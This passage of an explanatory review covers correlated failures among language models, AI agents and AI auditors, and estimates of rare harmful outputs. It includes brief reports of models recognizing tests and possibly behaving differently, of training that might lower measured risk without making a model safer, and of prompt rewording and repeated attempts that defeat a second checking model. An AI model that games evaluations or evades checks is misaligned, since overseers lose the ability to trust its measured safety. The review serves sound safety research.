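where h is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same questions. If both models are wrong 20 percent of the time and h is 0.4, the prediction is 4.4 percent.

| Study | What counts as shared | Out of which cases | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong option | Both models wrong | Random choice among wrong options |
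| Goel and colleagues | Same answer, weighted by probability | All questions | Independent models with the same accuracy |
| Tieman and Markou | Same wrong answer | At least one model wrong | Error rates and other models' wrong answers |

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which models would share mistakes without test results. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a pun, and ran them through a compression program. Two responses with similar patterns compress better together than apart. To remove the effect of length and character frequencies, they repeated the calculation with each response's characters shuffled. Models whose responses differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences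 in meaning alone predicted little or nothing.

The researchers then used the measure of diversity to choose groups of five models that answer by majority vote. The 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups gave 72.4 correct and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Groups of equally accurate models chosen without regard to diversity gave 71.6 correct and 12.7 wrong. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered.

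Removing one wrong answer in ten is worth the 100 prompts it takes, but the gain is far smaller than one would calculate by multiplying the models' failure probabilities. Tieman and Markou think the effect is small partly because the 38 models differ so little from one another, even though they come from 20 providers.

### Whether stronger models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, even if they have different makers and designs. Their regression for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy agree 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. This rises to 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while having the same maker adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds five points, a shared maker adds seven, and a shared design adds eight.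 Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Two strong models can fail together less often than two weak ones and still be further from independence. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 40 percent of questions and both wrong on 20 percent. If they give the same answer in half of those joint failures, they share a wrong answer on 10 percent of questions. Two strong models might each be wrong on 10 percent and both wrong on 5 percent, with the same answer in three quarters of their joint failures. They share a wrong answer on less than 4 percent of questions, so the strong pair is safer. But its joint failures are five times as frequent as they would be if the models failed independently, compared with 1.25 times for the weak pair.

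Some of the rise may come from the test questions. Strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so the ones they still get wrong are more likely to contain a trap that leads them to the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as sharing an error. Such cases make up a larger part of the counted errors as real errors become rarer. Neither effect establishes how much of the rise comes from similar training.

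### Whether a different maker helps

Most studies find that models from different makers make somewhat less similar errors than models from the same maker, though the difference is often small. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured error correlations among 15 models from nine makers. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same maker and 0.46 for models from different makers. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

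Models from different companies aren't necessarily different models. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which pairs of AI agents carried out retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent always ran a model from the French company Mistral and passed its work to the second, whose model varied. The researchers ran 6,000 missions with each choice of second agent, and an ordinary program scored the results.

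| Second agent | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Share expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90 percent | 24 percent |
| Different model, same maker | 74 percent | 28 percent |
| Different model, different maker | 79 percent | 23 percent |

A second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. When two agents ran on the same model, both failed on 36.3 percent of all missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, because bad work by the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But when two copies worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, both still failed in 83 to 85 percent of the missions where at least one did.

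Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the association in all six comparisons, but choosing a model from a different maker brought no consistent further improvement. The substitute from the same maker was the weaker model, failing by itself on 757 missions compared with 225 for the other, and that is the only reason it seems to do better in the table. The researchers tried just one substitute of each kind, so their results can't show whether the maker matters in general. They also distribute software for certifying groups of agents, which gives them an interest in showing that simple multiplication is unsafe. However, they registered their main hypotheses in advance and reported the one that failed.

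A lower correlation between models' errors may also make little practical difference. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how 15 open-weight models judged simple claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They read each model's judgment with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

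This follows from the φ formula, in which the joint error rate depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues estimate that a reduction in correlation of this size makes a difference of about one percentage point, whereas the share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs. A developer who needs a checker would therefore usually gain more from choosing an accurate model than from choosing one from a different maker, and could do worse by accepting a weaker model for variety.

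### When every model in a large group is wrong

Adding more models seems a natural way to compensate for weak independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models label 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Statisticians convert such a figure into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

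However many judges join the panel, it can't be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on less than one item, on average. They shared a bias toward reporting contradictions, which accounted for about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only a sixth of all items.

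The number of effective votes describes how much the panel's average verdict varies, not the chance that every model on the panel is wrong. That chance limits what a combination can achieve, because a vote, or a program that decides which model to trust, can only return an answer that some model has given.

Chen measured this limit for 67 models from 21 makers, including the leading ones of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Because 17 is a small count, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of language models predicted only 2.3 percent. On graduate-level science questions that required a written answer, every model failed on the same 12.7 percent. Grading mistakes can also make models appear to fail together. Chen had to regrade the answers after finding that an earlier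 scoring program had misjudged models that gave long responses.

In the same data, the best of 15 models was right 85 percent of the time on the harder benchmark, and at least one of the 15 was right 97 percent of the time. All 15 were wrong together on only 3 percent of questions, a fifth of the best model's error rate. A system that acts only when every model agrees would benefit from this diversity, though it would stop often. Picking the right answer when the models disagree is much harder. On the easier benchmarks, Chen tested four automatic methods of choosing a model, and none captured more than 9 percent of the possible gain. Two did worse than always using the best model.

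Employers that use different models can also all reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the employers had ranked them independently and at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. But applying to more employers helped the rest much less than it would have if the rankings had been independent.

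### What joint tests can certify

The simplest way to avoid assuming independence is to run the whole group of agents on the same tasks and count how often the group fails. Developers may lack this data, for example because they have tested their agents only in pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to calculate what can be proved from those partial results.

Take the three agents of their earlier example, each of which succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, while any two both succeed on 46.5 percent. There are eight possible patterns of success and failure. Their probabilities must add up to one and match the measurements. If all three agents succeed with probability t, the first one succeeds alone with probability

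0.60 − 2 × 0.465 + t.

This can't be negative, so t is at least 33 percent, and t can't exceed the 46.5 percent for two agents. The same arithmetic puts the probability that all three fail between 13 and 26.5 percent. If the agents failed independently, that probability would be 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, which the results for pairs rule out.

For larger groups, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows. They replace each measured percentage with a confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals simultaneously contain the true values at least 95 percent of the time, then look for the worst pattern that fits these intervals. A new model version, a different mix of tasks or a different arrangement of agents requires new measurements. The number of patterns also doubles with each added agent,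 from 16 for four agents to about 10^15 for fifty.

Incomplete data can considerably lower the rate of joint success that can be guaranteed. In a test of four agents over 717 missions, all four succeeded on 53.3 percent of the missions. Counting those joint successes directly supports a 95 percent lower limit of about 50 percent. With data only on groups of three or fewer, the linear program could guarantee just 41.2 percent, so it is better to test the full group together when possible.

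A fitted model of dependence gives a more precise estimate, but more data can narrow its range around a wrong value. In the earlier example of three agents, the standard model estimates that all three succeed 39.2 percent of the time, but the true figure could be as low as 33.0 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined how quickly this error makes the model's 95 percent lower limit unreliable as the test grows. They ran 200 simulations at each of several test sizes and counted how often the limit was below the true figure.

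| Number of tests | Limit correct when the model is wrong | Limit correct when the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36 percent | 95 percent |
| 500 | 7 percent | 96 percent |
| 1,000 | 3 percent | 96 percent |
| 2,000 | 1 percent | 94 percent |

The linear program's limit was correct every time.

All these methods need someone to judge whether each output is right. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. These six contradictions prove that the models share errors on at least 6 percent of the pairs. In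 the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks just like a confident correct answer. Depending on the dataset and probe, contradictions revealed between 5 and 77 percent of the probes' shared errors. A model trained to be consistent would produce few contradictions, however often it was wrong.

Developers may also want to check results as they arrive and stop testing once the results look good enough, but this makes ordinary confidence limits too optimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a method based on betting. To show that a group succeeds more often than some rate s, the tester starts with a stake of 1, which grows after each success and shrinks after each failure. If the true rate is s or less, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check after every task and accept the claim once the stake reaches 20.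 With the largest possible bet, the stake is multiplied by 1/s after each success and falls to zero at the first failure. Reaching 20 then takes about 3/(1 − s) successes in a row, the same number that the rule of three requires.

### Grading how independent an AI auditor is

Companies increasingly use AI agents to audit other AI agents. Professional rules for auditors cover conflicts of interest among people and firms, so an auditor can meet them while running the same model it is checking. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls and pays the auditor, which technical components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator would therefore score 0 if it used the audited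 company's own model to review the audited system's account of its actions.

The grade for shared components is 0 for the same model and tools, 1 for a different version, 2 for a different maker, and 3 for no shared trained component. A grade of 3 usually means adding a conventional program that checks the most important facts. If the makers don't disclose what their systems contain, the grade can't exceed 1.

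Ghanem and Al-Bander assign each grade a beta factor, which is the share of the auditor's misses that have a common cause with the audited system's misses. They assume that each system misses 10 percent of faults and calculate how many of the audited system's misses the auditor would catch.

| Grade for shared components | Assumed beta factor | Share of missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
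| 0 | 0.90 | 9.9 percent |
| 1 | 0.70 | 29.0 percent |
| 2 | 0.46 | 50.9 percent |
| 3 | 0.05 | 85.9 percent |

On these assumptions, an internal team with a different model and secure records would find and report at least 52 percent of missed faults, whichever kind of fault was considered. An outside firm that used the audited company's own model could find and report as little as 9 percent. The comparison is a sensible guide to where to spend money, but Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the beta factors instead of measuring them and warn against reading the results as detection rates for real audits. Only the grade 2 value has an empirical source, Kohli's panel of judges. That value is about ten times the maximum that the standard for safety electronics expects for diverse equipment.

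The correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't determine how often a large panel fails. A reader who replicated the calculations pointed out that the same correlation fits very different patterns of failure. Nine auditors all miss a fault 4.6 percent of the time if a few faults defeat every auditor of a given kind, but 0.9 percent of the time if faults simply vary in difficulty. Telling these cases apart would require testing panels of at least three auditors.

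*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a direct way to measure whether a model that checks software fails independently of the model that wrote it. Testers compare how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. If it misses 30 percent of the writer's flaws and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and multiplying the two models' failure rates would understate the number of flaws that escape by a factor of three. For a fair comparison, the planted flaws must be as hard to find as the writer's own, which is difficult to arrange. The article also lists six things that two models may share: training data, ancestry, training methods, tools, ways of checking and the standard against which they check. Buying from a different company changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestry, but much of the training data is likely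 to be the same.

### Errors common enough to count

All these studies measure frequent mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' main agents failed on more than a third of their missions. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave models from five companies 500 practical calculations. The models got 37 to 55 percent of them wrong, and the correlations between their errors were about 0.40 to 0.65. If two models are each wrong on 45 percent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 33 percent of questions, compared with 20 percent if their errors were independent. If two models each fail once in 1,000 tasks, the same correlation would make joint failures 500 times as frequent as they would be under independence.

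Nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same for such rare failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest to finding out when they replaced the first agent with stronger models. One of these, Grok 4.5, failed on 1.7 percent of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on 5.9 percent. If the agents had failed independently, both would have failed on about two missions. Both failed on 33, because the second agent failed every time the first one did. Joint failures were about 17 times as frequent as they would have been under independence, compared with 2.5 times for the two identical models, which failed far more often. Some of that increase may come from the handoff, since the second agent had to work with whatever the first one produced.

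With another strong model in first place, the experiment produced too few failures to measure how often the two agents failed together. That agent failed on only one of the 635 missions with usable results (0.16 percent), and the other agent failed on it too. The share of failures that the two agents had in common could have been anything from zero to a third.

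## Estimating how often several language models produce a rare harmful output

The experiments with strong agents had too few failures because each mission ended in a pass or a fail, and a pass did not show how close the agent had come to failing. Language models can provide more information. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. Developers can read those probabilities, or give the model the same prompt many times and count the results. A prompt that produced a safe answer may have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one.

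This is a serious reply to Butler and Finelli, whose calculations assume that testers know only how many failures occurred. Testers who also know how close each of a million inputs came to causing a failure may be able to predict failures too rare to have appeared in testing.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a method, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They start with the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a given prompt produces a particular harmful output. Testers measure p for a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and convert each value into a score,

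s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and puts probabilities of very different sizes on a manageable scale. Then they rank the scores. Roughly one prompt in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

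ln(fraction of prompts scoring above s) = as + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. They then extend it to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, to estimate the score of the worst of those prompts.

Suppose the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 prompts is 10^-6, the highest is 10^-4, and, for simplicity, the testers draw the line through those two points alone. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 changes the exponent from -6 to -4, and each further factor of ten divides it by 1.5 again. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2 percent, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent, and the worst in a million about 6.5 percent. The testers could therefore predict that some prompts in use would produce a harmful output fairly often, even if they had never seen one.

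The researchers tested the method on 100,000 model-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate without writing any answers. They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Prompts tested | Prompts in simulated use | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
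|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal curve, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

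In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The average forecasting error for the worst prompt fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The worst prompt's probability of producing this information sometimes rose from below one half in the test to above one half in simulated use, and the forecast predicted this in three out of four such cases.

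The results are useful, but they cover only simulated deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of prompts but had no way to check. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

A harmful output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because any given prompt seldom does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the first case in small models that always choose the most probable token, so only the prompt is random. It mainly used importance sampling, in which testers draw more of the prompts that are likely to cause the output, then give those prompts less weight to correct for the oversampling. On average, the paper's two importance sampling methods had lower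 errors than two methods that extrapolate from the model's typical internal activity.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches in the rarest cases. For probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt and so gives an estimate of zero. The better extrapolation method splits each record of internal activity into two parts and recombines them, turning n records into n² artificial ones. It treats the parts as independent although they are only known to be uncorrelated, so even an estimate for one model can depend on an unproven assumption of independence. The method also tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

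Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to the answers instead. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each harmful sample counts as one thousandth. About 50 of 500 samples would be harmful, giving an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 10^-4. The original model would most likely produce no harmful answers in 500 tries.

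The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An experiment with 313 harmful requests in the same paper shows why it is needed. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

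Importance sampling can still give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely or never fails in some of the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose a harmful answer can begin in two ways, each with probability 5 × 10^-5, and the altered model begins the first way 10 percent of the time but the second way only once in a million. A test of 500 samples would almost certainly miss the second way and give an estimate of about half the true probability. If the second way did appear once, its weight would be 50, and the estimate would be about 1,000 times too high.

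Newer methods try to reduce these problems or to require less access to the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. For errors that depend on the input, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a relative standard error of about 1 percent for models that fail on 0.01 to 0.1 percent of inputs. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 failures for that precision, or about 100 million runs at the lower failure rate.

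*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The method finds prompts that produce, for example, the worst tenth of answers, searches near them for the worst tenth of that group, and repeats this, multiplying the fractions. Five such steps reach a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the results changed substantially when they built it from a different model. They advise against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

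### Rare prompts of a different kind

The straight line extends the pattern of the worst prompts in the test, so it doesn't account for kinds of prompt that the test lacked. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make it comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred.

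Random variation in the test's highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true pattern is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low, and if the test leaves out a kind of prompt, the forecast is too low. In an experiment with real user prompts marked as toxic, each prompt received a score based on the chance that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

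Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its scores follow the line more closely. This cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts and by a factor of about 60 in a game where models had to keep a password secret. They warn that a model might learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, though they found no sign of this in their models. The training also requires examples of the rare prompts, so it offers little protection against kinds of prompts that nobody has thought of.

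### Two models answering the same prompt

Jones and colleagues study one model at a time, but their approach extends to two. Let p1(x) and p2(x) be the probabilities that the first and second models fail on prompt x. If each model draws its answer separately, one draw has no effect on the other, so both fail on that prompt with probability p1(x)p2(x). Averaging over the prompts in use gives

joint failure probability = mean of p1(x)p2(x) = (mean of p1)(mean of p2) + covariance of p1 and p2.

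Littlewood and Miller's formula for programs from two development processes has the same form, but its probabilities describe all the programs each process might produce, which makes them nearly impossible to measure. Here the probabilities describe two existing models, and testers can measure them by repeating the prompt to each model. The result applies to that particular pair.

Estimating each model's failure probability separately and multiplying the results takes far less sampling than waiting for joint failures. Suppose each of two models fails on a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries. Seeing both fail at once would take about a million paired tries. Giving the prompt to each model 10,000 times would produce about ten failures from each, enough to estimate both probabilities roughly, and their product is 10^-6. Multiplying is valid because the prompt is fixed and the answers are drawn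 separately, so nothing else can make them fail together. Testers could also score each prompt by this product and fit a line to the pair's highest scores, though nobody has shown that such a line would forecast joint failures well.

The saving applies only to chance in the answers. Even if the probabilities are known exactly for a million sampled prompts, the rule of three allows a kind of prompt that is absent from the sample to make up three in a million of those in use. If both models always fail on that kind, they fail together at a rate of 3 × 10^-6, however small the products of their failure probabilities were on the tested prompts. Claiming a lower rate requires some assumption about untested prompts, such as the straight line.

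A few prompts can dominate the average failure probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had a harm probability of 9.3 × 10^-7 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.0 × 10^-4 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The same rewording was the worst of the 25 for both models, raising the probabilities to 0.19 and 0.45. If each model's answer is sampled separately, the chance that both are harmful rises from about 2 × 10^-10 to 8.6 percent. If one prompt in a million used the new wording and the rest used the old one, that prompt would contribute about 460 times as much to the joint failure probability as all the others combined. For a second request that the paper shows, the worst rewording was different for each model.

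The product is no longer valid when one model reads the other's output. The second model's failure probability then depends on what the first one wrote, and the correct expression for prompt x is

p1(x) × (probability that the second model fails after reading a failed output from the first).

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 1 percent of the time, and so does a second model working alone. If the second model instead checks the first one's answer and accepts a wrong one 40 percent of the time, a wrong answer gets through 0.4 percent of the time. Multiplying the two models' separate error rates would give 0.01 percent. Testers can measure how often the second model accepts wrong answers by collecting some from the first model and showing them to the second. Those answers must be typical of the first model's real mistakes, and a version of that model deliberately altered to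 produce errors may make different mistakes.

Long conversations and shared tools create similar links. If both models search the web and find the same false page, the page has to count as part of the prompt.

### Independent mild failures and shared severe ones

Even when no model reads another's output, common failures may be a poor guide to rare ones. Suppose two models each make a mild error, such as getting a date wrong, on 1 percent of prompts, and these errors are independent. Each also fails severely, such as by giving usable instructions for a weapon, on one prompt in 100,000. A shared cause, perhaps a trick phrase that both learned from the same training text, makes both fail severely on one prompt in ten million.

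| Joint failures | Expected if independent | Expected in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, in a million test prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Severe, in a million test prompts | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Severe, in a billion prompts in use | 0.1 | 100 |

Testers who run a million prompts will see about 100 joint mild failures, as independence predicts. Each model will fail severely about ten times, and there is a 90 percent chance that they never do so on the same prompt. The testers could reasonably conclude that the models fail independently and estimate the rate of joint severe failures at 10^-10 per prompt, which is one-thousandth of the true rate.

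Testers would not detect the correlation between severe failures by measuring the failure correlation φ across all failures. φ is 0.01 for severe failures alone but only about 0.00001 across all failures, because mild failures are so much more common. In a million prompts, chance alone typically moves the measured value by 0.001, about 100 times the overall correlation.

Tail dependence describes what φ misses here. It concerns how often a prompt among the fraction u on which the first model behaves worst is also among the second model's worst fraction u. If the models are independent, this overlap equals u, so it shrinks to zero as u does. If it instead approaches a limit above zero, the models are tail dependent. In the example, the overlap is about 1 percent both for the worst hundredth of prompts and for the worst hundred-thousandth. That matches independence at the first level but is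 about 1,000 times too high for it at the second. No finite test can reach the limit, so testers have to report the overlap at a stated u.

The opposite pattern is also possible. If two models' risk scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the models share about 13 percent of their worst 1 in 100 inputs, but only about 1 percent of their worst 1 in 100,000. This pair shares many more ordinary failures than the pair in the example, but the same proportion of severe ones. Researchers have measured substantial correlations on common errors, but they can't infer from these alone how often two models will fail severely together.

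Averages can also hide severe failures of a single model. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score and reports them separately.

A more efficient test is to collect severe failures of one model and try the same prompts on the other. The joint failure probability is the first model's failure probability multiplied by the share of its failures that the second model repeats, whether or not the models fail independently. In the example, 300 severe failures of the first model would include about three shared ones, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. Finding 300 by ordinary sampling takes 30 million prompts. Importance sampling could find them much faster, but if the search never tries the trick phrase, the overlap will appear to be zero. Even a perfect search would need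 to find about 300,000 failures of the first model, none repeated by the second, to support the figure of 10^-10.

### Whose prompts the tests represent

All these rates are averages over a population of prompts, and users differ greatly in what they ask. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Zhao argues that assessors should state a model's reliability for particular users and conditions of use. Most benchmarks contain difficult tasks chosen to expose weaknesses, so a benchmark score doesn't measure how often a given user will encounter a failure. Zhao proposes a research program and has not yet tested the whole method.

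In the example, suppose that one user in 1,000 sends nearly all the prompts that make both models fail severely, and that everyone sends the same number of prompts. The joint severe failure rate is then about one in 10,000 for those users and nearly zero for everyone else, so the overall rate of one in ten million doesn't apply to either group.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. By that definition, the same model is less reliable for someone who gives it more tasks.

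Developers with many users can take their test prompts from real conversations. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI removed the last answer from past conversations, had a new model write a replacement, and counted the problems. Across several releases, its forecasts differed from the rates after release by a median factor of 1.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

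OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The joint severe failures in the example are 50 times rarer than that. Past conversations may also differ from future ones, because people use a more capable model in new ways. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two score distributions are very close by standard measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

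People who want a harmful answer can repeat a request, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts. Repetition alone is much slower when two models must fail at the same time. With the original wording of the request about xenophobia, an attacker would need several billion tries for an even chance of making Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B fail together, compared with eight tries for the reworded version. Searching for a better prompt can therefore remove nearly all the protection that the second model seemed to provide, and attackers will concentrate their prompts on the inputs that random testing is least likely to include.

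Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test, which could make several models look safe at once. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

### Numerical confidence in AI safety cases

Developers who want to rely on such estimates have to combine them with other evidence, for example in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The conclusion of that part holds only if all seven of its components are sound, so 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3 percent confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95).

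That product assumes that doubts about the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues also added the doubts, which does not require independence, and reached nearly the same figure, because seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to 4.9 percent. Confidence of 95 percent in each component would guarantee only 65 percent confidence in the conclusion. The researchers expected even 99.3 percent confidence in each component to be very hard to justify, particularly for judgments about future events. They consider it an open question whether any practical method could justify the much higher confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

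Very high confidence matters because even a small doubt can account for nearly all of the expected failure rate, as it can for two reactor channels. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence. But the arguments, like redundant channels, could all fail together if they rely on the same test prompts or the same program for judging answers.

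They also propose having language models estimate the probabilities instead of experts, using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert opinions. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not more accurate if the models share misconceptions. In that case, agreement among the models would be weak evidence that the estimates are right.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that going from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". They also note that developers of the most advanced models don't provide safety cases that customers could build on. A company that combines two such models therefore has to argue, without a detailed safety case for either one, that they rarely fail together.
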